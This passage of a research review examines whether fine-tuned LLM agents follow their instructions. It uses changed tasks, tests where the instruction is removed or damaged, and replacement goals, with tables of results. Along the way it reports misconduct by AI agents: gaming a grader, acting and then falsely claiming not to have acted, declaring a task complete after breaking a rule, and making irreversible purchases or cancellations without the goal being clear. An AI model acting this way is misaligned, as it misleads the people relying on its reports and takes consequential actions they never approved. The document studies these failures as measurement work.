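A random change might make no difference or make the task impossible. AGNI therefore keeps a changed task only if the original reference solution fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once. It also discards tasks on which GPT-5.5 games the grader.

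On 140 pairs of original and changed tasks, the average success of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. On two other sets of pairs, the gaps were 26.0 and 16.5 points. The models that did best on the original tasks did not always adapt best. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%.

An agent that sticks to a routine will fail these tests, but so will one that pursues the goal and cannot find a way around the obstacle. To separate detecting a change from handling it, Singh and colleagues also stated the change in the instruction, without advice on how to respond. This recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, so the models could usually solve the changed task once they were told what was different. The recovery is also some evidence that the models use their instructions, since the added statement could help only if they used it.

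Without the statement, many agents noticed that something was wrong and carried on anyway. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry a failed approach.

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, either on ordinary tasks alone or on a mixture of ordinary and changed tasks. The test tasks were new in every case. The last column is the success rate on changed tasks divided by the success rate on original tasks.

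| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| Ordinary tasks, and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary training widened the gap between success in the original and changed environments by 16.6 points. This reflects the agent's higher starting point rather than greater rigidity, since the share of its success that it kept after the change stayed at 20%. Training on changed environments raised that share to almost half, with little or no loss of performance on the original tasks.

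### From one environment to four others

Xi and colleagues tested the largest kind of shift. They trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested each agent in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (a text game about crafting Minecraft items).

Let $M_0(e)$ be the base model's score in environment $e$, averaged over eight attempts per task, and let $M_s(e)$ be its score there after training in environment $s$. The two measures are

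$$\Delta\text{Held-In}(s) = M_s(s) - M_0(s)$$

$$\Delta\text{Held-Out}(s) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{e \neq s}\left(M_s(e) - M_0(e)\right)$$

The first is the improvement in the training environment, and the second is the average improvement in the other four.

| Training environment | 3B, held-in | 3B, held-out | 7B, held-in | 7B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
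| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

The contrast between held-in and held-out gains is clearest for the 3B model trained on ALFWorld, which gained 78.62 points in ALFWorld and an average of 4.91 in other environments. Averaged across all training environments, the 3B model gained 51 points in held-in environments and 3.3 in held-out ones, while the 7B model gained 41 and 3.4.

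The held-out averages combine very different results from individual environments. The ALFWorld-trained 3B model improved by 10.4 points in TextCraft and 6.6 in WebShop, but its SearchQA score barely changed. The BabyAI-trained 7B model's average change is negative because its WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. It gained an average of 1.8 points in the other three environments.

Xi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the interface and to prior knowledge. TextCraft and BabyAI, which require little prior knowledge, were the easiest environments to transfer to. ALFWorld and SearchQA were the hardest, which they attribute to strict rules about valid actions and uninformative feedback. Training in one environment also improved performance in similar ones. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.48 points, apparently because the agent learned to search for key details,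 whereas the base model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box.

They suggest a more specific cause for the collapse after BabyAI training. BabyAI was the only one of the five environments that listed the valid actions at every step, and they think the agent came to depend on that list. Their own results make this doubtful as a full explanation, because the 3B model trained with the same list and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. In ALFWorld the two models' scores again moved in opposite directions, with the 3B model falling from 13.19 to 4.50 and the 7B model rising slightly. The earlier version of the study called transfer to new environments "weaker". The conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable", which fits these results better.

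A student project at Stanford tested the explanation by training the 3B model on BabyAI with and without the list. The agent trained with the list scored 32.1% in BabyAI and the one trained without it scored 32.3%, up from the base model's 27.3%. Both stayed at the base model's 1.3% in ALFWorld. When the students withheld the list during testing, the BabyAI score of the agent trained with it fell to 27.3%. The base model's score fell further, from 27.3% to 18.8%, so training with the list had not made the model more dependent on it. These results are only weak evidence against the explanation, because each condition had one training run and the ALFWorld score, one success in 80 games, left almost no room for a fall. The project also did not test WebShop or the 7B model, where the collapse happened.

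### When held-out scores fall

Liu, Guan and colleagues found losses, unlike Xi and colleagues, who had mostly found small gains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL in one of four environments, tested it in the other three, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds. The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its success rate there could hardly fall. They therefore prepared two starting policies that could do some of the tasks. The table gives success rates for the second policy, in percent.

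| RL training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve held-out scores are below the starting score, but Sokoban was the only environment that was new to fine-tuning. The starting policy had already gone through SFT on episodes from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Nine of the twelve drops are in those three environments, and part of the loss there is forgetting.

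The other starting policy shows this more clearly. It had trained on WebShop for 20 steps of RL, which raised its success there from almost zero to 34.4%. Another 150 steps in either ALFWorld or Sokoban cut that to about 15%. The policy had never trained on Sokoban, and its success there rose slightly, from 12.5% to 14.0% after ALFWorld training and to 12.8% after more WebShop training. But forgetting recent training doesn't explain every drop, because the policy had never trained on ALFWorld either, and its success there fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after the additional WebShop training.

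Xi and colleagues started from the general Qwen models without first training them on the test environments, which may partly explain why they saw fewer losses. The two studies also used different model families, so the comparison is rough.

Liu, Guan and colleagues next asked which training environments harmed held-out performance least. Better held-out scores correlated with state richness, measured as the average number of characters in a state, and planning complexity, measured as the average length of an episode. ScienceWorld and Sokoban, the two best training environments, had long states and long episodes. WebShop had long states but shorter episodes. ALFWorld ranked last, with states about half as long as those in the other environments. Realism seemed to matter less. An agent trained on Sokoban's abstract puzzles did better in ScienceWorld than one trained on ALFWorld's household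 chores, even though the chores are much more like ScienceWorld's laboratory work.

Four environments are very few for a correlation, a limitation noted in the study. The measure of planning complexity, episode length, is also hard to interpret because every failed episode counts as the maximum of 50 steps. The four environments rank in the same order by episode length as by the starting policy's failure rate, so the measure may reflect little more than how difficult each environment was for that model.

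The evidence is better for state richness, which Liu, Guan and colleagues varied experimentally. In about half of the training episodes, they included extra details in the agent's observations that were unrelated to its goal. An agent asked to slice an apple might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor shows a shopping page. The task, the actions and the reward stayed the same.

The added detail improved 11 of 15 held-out scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. The benefit was sometimes large. For the second starting policy, ALFWorld success after WebShop training was 25.8% with the added detail, up from 17.0% without it and above the starting score. Success in the training environment never fell by more than four points. Two of the three declines were in Sokoban, with the starting policy trained only on WebShop, so the method is less reliable for environments that are entirely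 new to fine-tuning.

State randomisation could plausibly make an agent pay more attention to its instruction, because which details are irrelevant depends on the goal. An apple's colour matters if the user asked for the agent to slice the red one, but not if any apple will do. The experiment does not test this, since it measures success in other environments and never changes the goal while keeping the context fixed.

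Written reasoning also affected transfer. The first starting policy, trained on ALFWorld without reasoning before each action, succeeded in 77.0% of ALFWorld tasks but only 0.8% of WebShop tasks. With reasoning, it succeeded in 73.0% and 15.2%, respectively. A developer who tested only in ALFWorld would have chosen the agent that transferred far worse. But reasoning did not always help transfer. After WebShop training, the agents without reasoning did better in Sokoban.

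### Wider training and a larger model

These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, each trained in a single environment. Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office-style tasks in 27 categories, using spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and other tools, often several at once. They first trained it on 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, then trained it with RL. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 held-out tasks of the same kind, and it also improved on five outside benchmarks.

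| Benchmark | What the agent does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calls to software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs and changes to existing software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The average gain on the outside benchmarks is 5.4 points, about a third of the gain on the held-out office tasks. For the small models of Xi and colleagues, the held-out gain was less than a tenth of the held-in gain. An earlier study from the same company, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), also found positive transfer after training in a simulated customer-support environment, including a 7.4% improvement on the closely related retail part of τ²-Bench.

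The two software benchmarks are the most interesting because the training tasks included no software engineering. Toolathlon is a less independent test, since the training environment reused some of its tool servers. The results come from a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their reward gave low-scoring attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally, so part of the improvement may come from the agent attempting more tasks and giving up less often.

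Mehta and colleagues also compared the model's behaviour before and after training, and some of the differences involve how it followed instructions. In a course-scheduling task, the original model noted that it could choose courses at only one level, then broke this rule while fixing a problem with the number of credits, and still declared the task complete. In a software task, the original model undid the change it had been asked to make because an outdated test expected the old behaviour, whereas the trained model recognised that the test was outdated. The comparison focused on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, so it does not show how often training made the model keep to its instructions.

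## Removing or garbling the instruction

The simplest way to test whether an agent needs its instruction is to delete it and leave everything else unchanged. Without a goal, the agent in the book example has no basis for choosing between the shelf and the desk, so it should usually ask what the user wants.

### The placeholder test

Liu and colleagues ran this test on five released models without training them further. They took 400 states from the middle of recorded episodes, 150 each from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 100 from WebShop. In each state they replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" and left the past actions, current observation, available actions, operating instructions and step budget unchanged. They prompted the models to write out their thinking and then give either one action or one question for the user. Each model responded ten times to each state, for a total of 20,000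 responses.

The test would fail if the history revealed the goal, so Liu and colleagues used scripts to confirm that the original task text appeared nowhere in the prompt. They also removed earlier reasoning from the history and excluded WebShop histories with search queries, because those queries may repeat the features the user asked for. Object names, completed actions and selected options stayed visible.

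The table gives the percentage of responses that were ordinary actions. The rest were requests for the task or, in at most 8% of cases, responses without an identifiable answer.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

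GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek asked for the task in more than half of their ScienceWorld responses, far more often than in the other two environments. The interface may partly explain this. ScienceWorld has a built-in command, "task", for requesting the task description, and about 93% of the requests there used it. In the other environments, a model could ask only through the question option the experimenters had added. But the three Qwen models also had the "task" command in ScienceWorld and hardly used it.

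### When the history suggests a next step

Liu and colleagues then sorted the states by whether the visible record pointed to a next action. In a cued-continuation state, the record supports at least one concrete next action. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe can open the safe. In an unresolved-choice state, the agent still has to choose an object, destination, attribute or procedure, as when it holds the phone but has not gone anywhere with it. The researchers left out ambiguous states.

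The table gives the percentage of responses that were actions, first in cued-continuation states and then in unresolved-choice states.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7 / 28.9 | 60.2 / 1.8 | 100 / 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.7 / 14.3 | 58.4 / 13.9 | 99.8 / 92.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.3 / 58.3 | 95.8 / 87.5 | 98.0 / 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5 / 95.4 | 95.8 / 92.1 | 96.4 / 87.8 |
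| Qwen3-32B | 96.3 / 76.9 | 97.2 / 87.5 | 99.2 / 99.2 |

In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol almost always acted when the next step looked obvious and usually asked when it did not. Qwen3-8B acted nearly every time in both cases, so its overall action rate was higher, but its behaviour depended much less on whether the next step looked obvious.

The sorting rules used neither the hidden task nor the models' responses. Liu and colleagues fixed the WebShop groups before generating any responses, but the groupings in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld were exploratory, and people reviewed them afterwards. The largest gaps come from these two environments, so their exact size should be treated with some caution. The states also came from different points in different episodes, so the two groups may differ in more than the cue.

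### Harmless exploration and inferred goals

Acting without a goal is sometimes reasonable. For example, looking inside a cabinet commits the agent to nothing and may be useful whatever the user wants. Liu and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, judge whether each action depended on the missing goal, suited all the plausible goals, or only gathered information. It also recorded whether the response acknowledged that the task was missing or unclear.

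Many responses did acknowledge the missing goal and acted anyway. In WebShop, DeepSeek explicitly acknowledged it in 920 of 960 actions, and the judge classed all 920 as dependent on the goal. For the three Qwen models in WebShop, the judge classed about 99% of acknowledged actions this way. Across DeepSeek and the Qwen models, the share was 48% to 90% in ALFWorld and 38% to 61% in ScienceWorld. Harmless exploration could therefore explain many of these actions in ScienceWorld but almost none in WebShop.

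The classification is of little use for GPT-5.6-Sol, because Liu and colleagues report goal dependence only for actions accompanied by an acknowledgement, and the model acknowledged the missing task in only about 50 of its 2,717 actions. It may still have detected that the task was missing, since the analysis it returned had a median length of 106 characters, against 3,056 for DeepSeek, which left little room to mention the problem. Some of its 81.3% in ALFWorld may well be exploration. The judge's labels were consistent, matching 94% to 96% of the time when it repeated 150 cases, but their accuracy has not been verified.

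In one response, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the prompt did not state the user's goal but continued anyway. The previous action had selected grey on a product page for curtains. The model reasoned that grey must have been a requirement ("otherwise why click it?") and clicked the buy button, which left no chance to correct a wrong guess.

The model's reasoning was plausible, since the agent that produced the recording had read the task and probably clicked grey for a reason. The checks removed the wording of the goal but kept the evidence left by an agent pursuing it, so a model could still infer the goal. This is a more serious objection to the test than the possibility of harmless exploration. A phone carried to a safe, for example, suggests both the next action and the goal. The higher action rates in cued-continuation states would therefore be expected whether the model infers the goal or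 merely continues a routine.

The judge's labels do not distinguish a well-founded guess from a thoughtless continuation. The judge called an action goal-dependent if the visible objects or options supported another goal that would require a different action, and it did not accept earlier choices as confirmation of what the user wanted, so both kinds of action could get the same label. Comparing the chosen actions with the hidden goals would show how often the models guessed correctly. But even a fairly good guess is a poor reason to make an irreversible purchase when the agent could have asked the user.

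Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap in question answering, where there is no action history to continue. Models often identified ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but overwhelmingly answered directly when given only the question. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

### Complete episodes with damaged instructions

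In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues started each episode at the beginning, so the models had no recorded history to take clues from. They gave the same five models incomplete or contradictory instructions instead of blank ones. In ALFWorld, they cut the instruction down to keywords, such as "kettle shelf" for "put a kettle in the shelf". In ScienceWorld, they removed either the rule linking a result to a particular box or the direction of a comparison. In WebShop, they added a conflicting requirement, such as a second size.

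Each model attempted 150 episodes per environment under three conditions: with the full instruction, with the damaged instruction and permission to ask questions, and with the damaged instruction and no way to ask. All 6,750 episodes were scored against the original goal. If GPT-5.4 judged that a question concerned a missing requirement, the agent received the full instruction. Other questions got an empty reply.

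The table averages the five models' results, in percent.

| Environment | Success, full instruction | Success, damaged, may ask | Success, damaged, cannot ask | Episodes with no question when asking was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 84.5 | 78.5 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 59.3 | 36.1 | 32.0 | 68.7 |
| WebShop | 20.3 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 95.2 |

The agents asked no questions in 1,849 (82.2%) of the 2,250 episodes where they could have. Averaged over the three environments, damaging the instruction cut success from 54.7% to 40.4% when the agents could not ask questions, and letting them ask raised it only to 42.7%.

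Some of the damaged instructions were still clear enough to follow, so 82.2% is not a failure rate. GPT-5.6-Sol, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5-Plus asked almost no questions in ALFWorld, and their success rates changed by less than five points, because an instruction like "kettle shelf" leaves little doubt about what to do. Qwen3-8B's success rate, however, fell from 72.0% to 53.3% there, even though it was allowed to ask.

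The evidence of harm is clearest in ScienceWorld, because an agent cannot work out a missing box rule by exploring the laboratory. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 84.0% of episodes with the full instruction and in 52.0% when the instruction was damaged but it could ask questions. It asked nothing in 59 of the 62 episodes that it completed with the full instruction but failed with the damaged one. In some of those 59, it chose the wrong box.

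Asking helps only if the model asks the right question. Qwen3-8B asked a question in 54.7% of its ScienceWorld episodes, more than any other model, but obtained the full instruction in only 12.7%. Questions about where an object is or how to carry out a procedure did not count.

### Penalising needless questions

An agent that asks for clarification at every step would score perfectly on the placeholder test but be useless in practice. The test therefore needs matching cases in which the instruction is complete and the agent should act.

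*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one version and decline or ask for clarification on the other. The two versions differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. One kind of change removes a necessary detail, as in a request to send "the patient's record" without saying which patient.

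The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that decides at random scores on average at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action, but only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Paired accuracy averaged about 51% in the category with missing details.

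*AgentAbstain* also compares what agents did with what they told the user. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should not have acted, it carried out the action and then claimed it had not. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. An evaluation based only on the final message could have counted such runs as successes.

Every run in this benchmark starts with an empty history, so the results do not show whether a long sequence of earlier actions makes an agent less likely to stop. The placeholder test uses such histories but lacks the paired cases. A combined test would present each recorded state once with its full instruction and once with the placeholder, and would count any question the agent asks as an error when the full instruction is present.

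Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, applied a similar control in ALFWorld and WebShop by removing details from half the tasks. When an ordinary prompt told GPT-5.1 to seek clarification if details were missing, it asked in only 8.5% of the incomplete WebShop tasks. Only 23.5% of the tasks in which it asked were incomplete, compared with about 50% if it had asked at random.

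How often a model asks also depends heavily on the prompt. Matsnev tried a prompt that makes the agent first rate how incomplete the request is and ask if the rating reaches 0.5. With this prompt, GLM-4.7 asked in 82.9% of incomplete WebShop tasks, up from 30.0%, while GPT-5.1 rose only to 10.5%. An action rate from the placeholder test therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and might be very different under another.

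### Whether fine-tuning is the cause

The placeholder test alone does not show that fine-tuning makes agents ignore their instructions, because it used five models that their developers had already trained and did not compare them with earlier versions. To look for a change during training, Liu and colleagues used replacement goals instead.

Another plausible cause is "compliance bias". In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents have this bias because training from human feedback, benchmark scores and product metrics all reward proceeding over pausing. A model with this bias might follow clear instructions well and still act on "xxxx", because it has learned that users and graders prefer an action to a question.

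An older experiment tested more directly whether training depends on the content of instructions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks, each with a written definition, so that it can handle new ones. They trained T5 models with 770 million parameters on either the original definitions or stripped-down ones, which listed only the permitted labels for classification tasks and were empty for tasks with free-form answers. When tested on new tasks with the same kind of definition they were trained on, the two groups of models scored almost the same.

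Much of the apparent gain came from learning which answers were allowed. With one training example per task, instruction tuning raised exact-match accuracy on classification from about 13% to 43%, roughly the 42.6% achieved by guessing at random among the permitted labels. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the models learned something beyond which labels were permitted.

The definitions mattered somewhat more in later models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 59.2% on classification after training with the original definitions and 56.6% with the stripped-down ones. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already trained on varied instructions, depended more on the definitions. Without further training, its score on free-form tasks dropped from 44.4 to 34.8 when Kung and Peng removed them.

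These prompts also contained one or two worked examples, which often reveal the task by themselves, so the definition may have added little. A goal likewise adds little when the agent's history already reveals it. The models trained on stripped-down definitions were also tested on stripped-down definitions, so the results show that a model can do well without the full text, but not that a model trained with the full text ignores it.

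## Replacing the instruction with a different goal

An agent that keeps acting when its instruction is replaced with "xxxx" may have inferred the goal from its history. A stronger test rules out this explanation by giving the agent a clear new goal. The experimenter keeps the rest of the context, replaces the instruction with one the agent could still carry out, and picks a step where the recorded next action is wrong for the new goal.

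The idea comes from research on language datasets. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that experts make small edits to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changes. A model that relies on a superficial cue tends to give its old answer to the edited item. Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) applied the method to robots in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* and distinguished edits that change the expected behaviour from those that don't. In one simulated task, they changed "right" to "left" in a command to push a block, and the policy still pushed it to the right.

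### Building a valid pair

A poorly chosen new goal makes the test meaningless. If the goal is impossible, no action is better than any other, and if the recorded action also serves the new goal, an agent that repeats it has not made a mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore checked every pair of goals by running them in the environment.

The researchers chose replacement goals from those already in each environment, leaving out any that appeared in the fine-tuning data. For each candidate, they restored the recorded history and ran two continuations. One began with the recorded action and completed the original goal, and the other completed the replacement goal. This showed that both goals were achievable from the same point. They discarded steps that suited both goals, and people reviewed whether the recorded action conflicted with the new one.

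The definition of a conflict depends on the environment. In ALFWorld, the test uses moments when the agent picks something up or puts it down. For a pick-up, the new goal requires a different type of object that the agent could take instead. For a put-down, the new goal keeps the type of object but changes its destination or the cleaning, heating or cooling it needs. The recorded placement must immediately complete the original goal and fail to meet the new one.

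In ScienceWorld, the test includes only steps where the recorded action selects an object, destination or answer that the new goal rules out. If the new goal changes only which box stands for which answer, the test excludes the measurement steps because the agent still has to take them. The restored laboratory must also match the original, with each object's temperature within 0.1 °C of its original value.

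The original and new WebShop goals differ in exactly one option, such as red instead of blue. The recorded action either selects the original option or buys the product with that option selected. The recorded continuation must earn full reward under the original goal and less under the new one. Correcting the option before the purchase must earn full reward under the new goal.

This produced 458 pairs: 161 in ALFWorld, 125 in ScienceWorld and 172 in WebShop.

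In one ALFWorld pair, the agent is at a drawer, holding a cellphone, and the recorded action is to put the phone in the drawer. The replacement instruction is "put two cellphone in safe". A replay confirmed that seven actions complete this goal: going to the safe, opening it, putting the phone inside, going to a shelf, taking a second phone, returning to the safe and putting that phone inside.

Liu and colleagues tested a Qwen3-8B agent on this case after 800 SFT updates. The agent restated the new task correctly at the start of its reasoning, so it had not overlooked the instruction, but it then put the phone in the drawer.

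### Persistence during fine-tuning

Source-action persistence measures how often this happens. The model gives five responses to each pair under the replacement instruction, and

$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{responses that repeat the recorded action}}{\text{all sampled responses}}$$

A response without a single readable action stays in the denominator and counts as a non-match.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models separately in each environment. The table gives persistence in percent before fine-tuning, after 20 updates and after 800.

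| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 / 6.6 / 21.1 | 0.5 / 2.4 / 10.2 | 10.0 / 10.3 / 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 / 3.5 / 14.3 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 6.6 | 7.4 / 5.5 / 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1 / 5.7 / 15.3 | 0.5 / 2.7 / 7.8 | 6.2 / 5.9 / 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 / 2.1 / 18.9 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 9.1 | 6.3 / 7.2 / 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 / 11.1 / 42.9 | 0.0 / 1.8 / 16.3 | 0.1 / 3.4 / 19.5 |
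| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 / 8.4 / 37.9 | 0.2 / 3.7 / 13.3 | 2.3 / 4.1 / 17.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 / 14.0 / 55.0 | 2.2 / 8.6 / 33.1 | 4.9 / 1.9 / 22.9 |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 cases and fell slightly, from 10.0% to 8.6%, for Qwen3-4B in WebShop. The rise was largest in ALFWorld for Ministral-8B, which ended up repeating the wrong action in more than half of its responses. Larger models were not reliably safer, since Qwen3-32B ended with higher persistence than Qwen3-8B in all three environments. The study's confidence intervals reflect the choice of test cases but not the variation between training runs, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

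Training on more varied data reduced persistence mainly in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three datasets together for 2,400 updates, which repeats each example about as often as 800 updates on one dataset. Persistence ended at 7.2% in ALFWorld, about half that of the agent trained only on ALFWorld. It ended at 5.9% in ScienceWorld and 11.4% in WebShop, barely lower than for the agents trained separately on each. In all three environments, persistence was higher than before fine-tuning.

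Teaching the agent to restate its task did not prevent the problem either. The agent in the cellphone example had learned from successful GPT-5.4 episodes in which every response began by restating the task. Persistence still rose between the 20th and the 800th update in all three environments.

RL increased Qwen3-4B's persistence, even though the reward in RL depends on the goal. After 200 updates of GRPO, persistence had risen from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. An added training term reduced these increases but did not eliminate them. SFT, by contrast, had slightly reduced the same model's persistence in WebShop.

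An agent with low persistence may still fail to do the new task. For the agent trained on all three datasets, Liu and colleagues counted how often the response matched one next action that a replay had shown to work. The match rate was 77.8% on WebShop, 24.6% on ScienceWorld and 13.3% on ALFWorld. About 80% of the ALFWorld responses therefore matched neither the old action nor the verified one. Some of these were probably good actions, since a goal can have several solutions and the agent in the cellphone example could reasonably fetch the second phone first. Others may have been useless, and the published figures do not separate the two.

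Persistence also describes a single step, not the outcome of the episode. The WebShop score counts wrong options, which the agent can still correct, together with wrong purchases, which are final.

### Correcting for how often the agent takes the action anyway

A low persistence score before fine-tuning may have little to do with following the new goal. The base model may rarely take the recorded action under any instruction, perhaps because it tends to take another route or writes its answer in a format that the scoring program rejects. Its persistence would then be close to zero whichever goal it was given. After SFT, it may take the recorded action more often under every instruction, including the new one, which could account for some of the rise in persistence.

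The remedy is to test the same model in the same context under the original instruction $g$ as well as the replacement $g'$, and divide:

$$R = \frac{P(a_{\text{src}} \mid g', c)}{P(a_{\text{src}} \mid g, c)}$$

Here $a_{\text{src}}$ is the recorded action, and each probability is the share of responses that match it. An $R$ of 1 means the agent takes the action as often under the new goal as under the original one, and an $R$ of 0 means it never takes the action under the new goal. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect.

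| Invented example | Match rate, original instruction | Persistence, replacement instruction | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 1% | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned agent A | 80% | 14% | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned agent B | 28% | 14% | 0.50 |

Both fine-tuned agents have 14 times the persistence of the base model. But the new goal reduces how often agent A takes the recorded action by a slightly larger proportion than it does for the base model. The proportional reduction is smaller for agent B, so only agent B has become less responsive by this measure.

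Readers cannot calculate $R$ for the real agents because Liu and colleagues report match rates only for the replacement instructions, although they also sampled five responses under each original instruction. The scores after 20 updates are a partial substitute, because by then a model has probably learned the expected format. Persistence still rose between the 20th and 800th updates in 20 of the 21 cases, but the match rate under the original instruction probably rose as well.

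The published figures allow a rough check. A fine-tuned agent can match the recorded action at most 100% of the time under the original instruction, so its $R$ is at least as large as its persistence. For Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, $R$ is therefore at least 0.143 after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, $R$ was 0.006 divided by the base model's match rate, which is below 0.143 if that rate was more than about 4%. The rate was very likely higher than that, because the base model completed 72% of ALFWorld episodes with the full instruction, and it could hardly have done so if it almost never made the obvious placement.

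The same calculation for the other models in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld gives thresholds of about 11% or less. The objection therefore probably does not overturn the finding in these environments, although the true size of the increase is unknown. In WebShop, however, the base models would need match rates of about 43% for Qwen3-32B, 62% for Qwen3-8B and 80% for Qwen3-14B for a rise in $R$ to be certain. The modest increases for these models there could come largely from better imitation of the recordings.

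However, $R$ becomes unstable when the match rate under the original instruction is very low. A 1% match rate in ALFWorld would mean that only eight of 805 responses matched. Gardner and colleagues' measure, contrast consistency, avoids the division by giving credit only if the model is correct on every item in a contrast set. For agents, it would require a suitable action under both the original and the replacement goal. A base model that rarely does anything useful would then get no credit for avoiding the recorded action. But the experimenter would have to decide which actions are suitable, which is harder than checking for one recorded command.

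Failing the test is more informative than passing it, whichever measure an experimenter uses. As Gardner and colleagues point out, contrast sets can show that a model gets some cases wrong, but they cover too few cases to confirm that it gets the rest right.

### Attention to the instruction

Liu and colleagues also measured how much attention weight the models placed on the instruction. These models process each token by drawing on earlier ones, and attention weights set how much they draw on each. The weights for one token sum to 1. Each model has many attention heads spread across its layers, and each head computes its own set of weights.

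For each test case $i$, the measure is the average weight that a token of the response gives to a token of the instruction:

$$T_i = \frac{1}{|Q_i|\,|\mathcal{L}|\,|\mathcal{H}|\,|K_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\sum_{k \in K_i}\alpha^{(i)}_{\ell,h}(q,k)$$

$Q_i$ contains the response tokens and $K_i$ the instruction tokens. $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{H}$ are the sets of layers and heads, and $\alpha^{(i)}_{\ell,h}(q,k)$ is the attention weight from token $q$ to token $k$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. For each environment, Liu and colleagues used the same 500 prompts and prerecorded responses throughout training. Because the models processed these responses instead of generating their own, a change in $T_i$ cannot come from a change in the responses.

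During SFT, attention to the instruction fell overall and attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, most attention heads gave the instruction less weight after 800 updates than before, and the median share of such heads was 77%. Qwen3-4B showed the same overall shift after RL.

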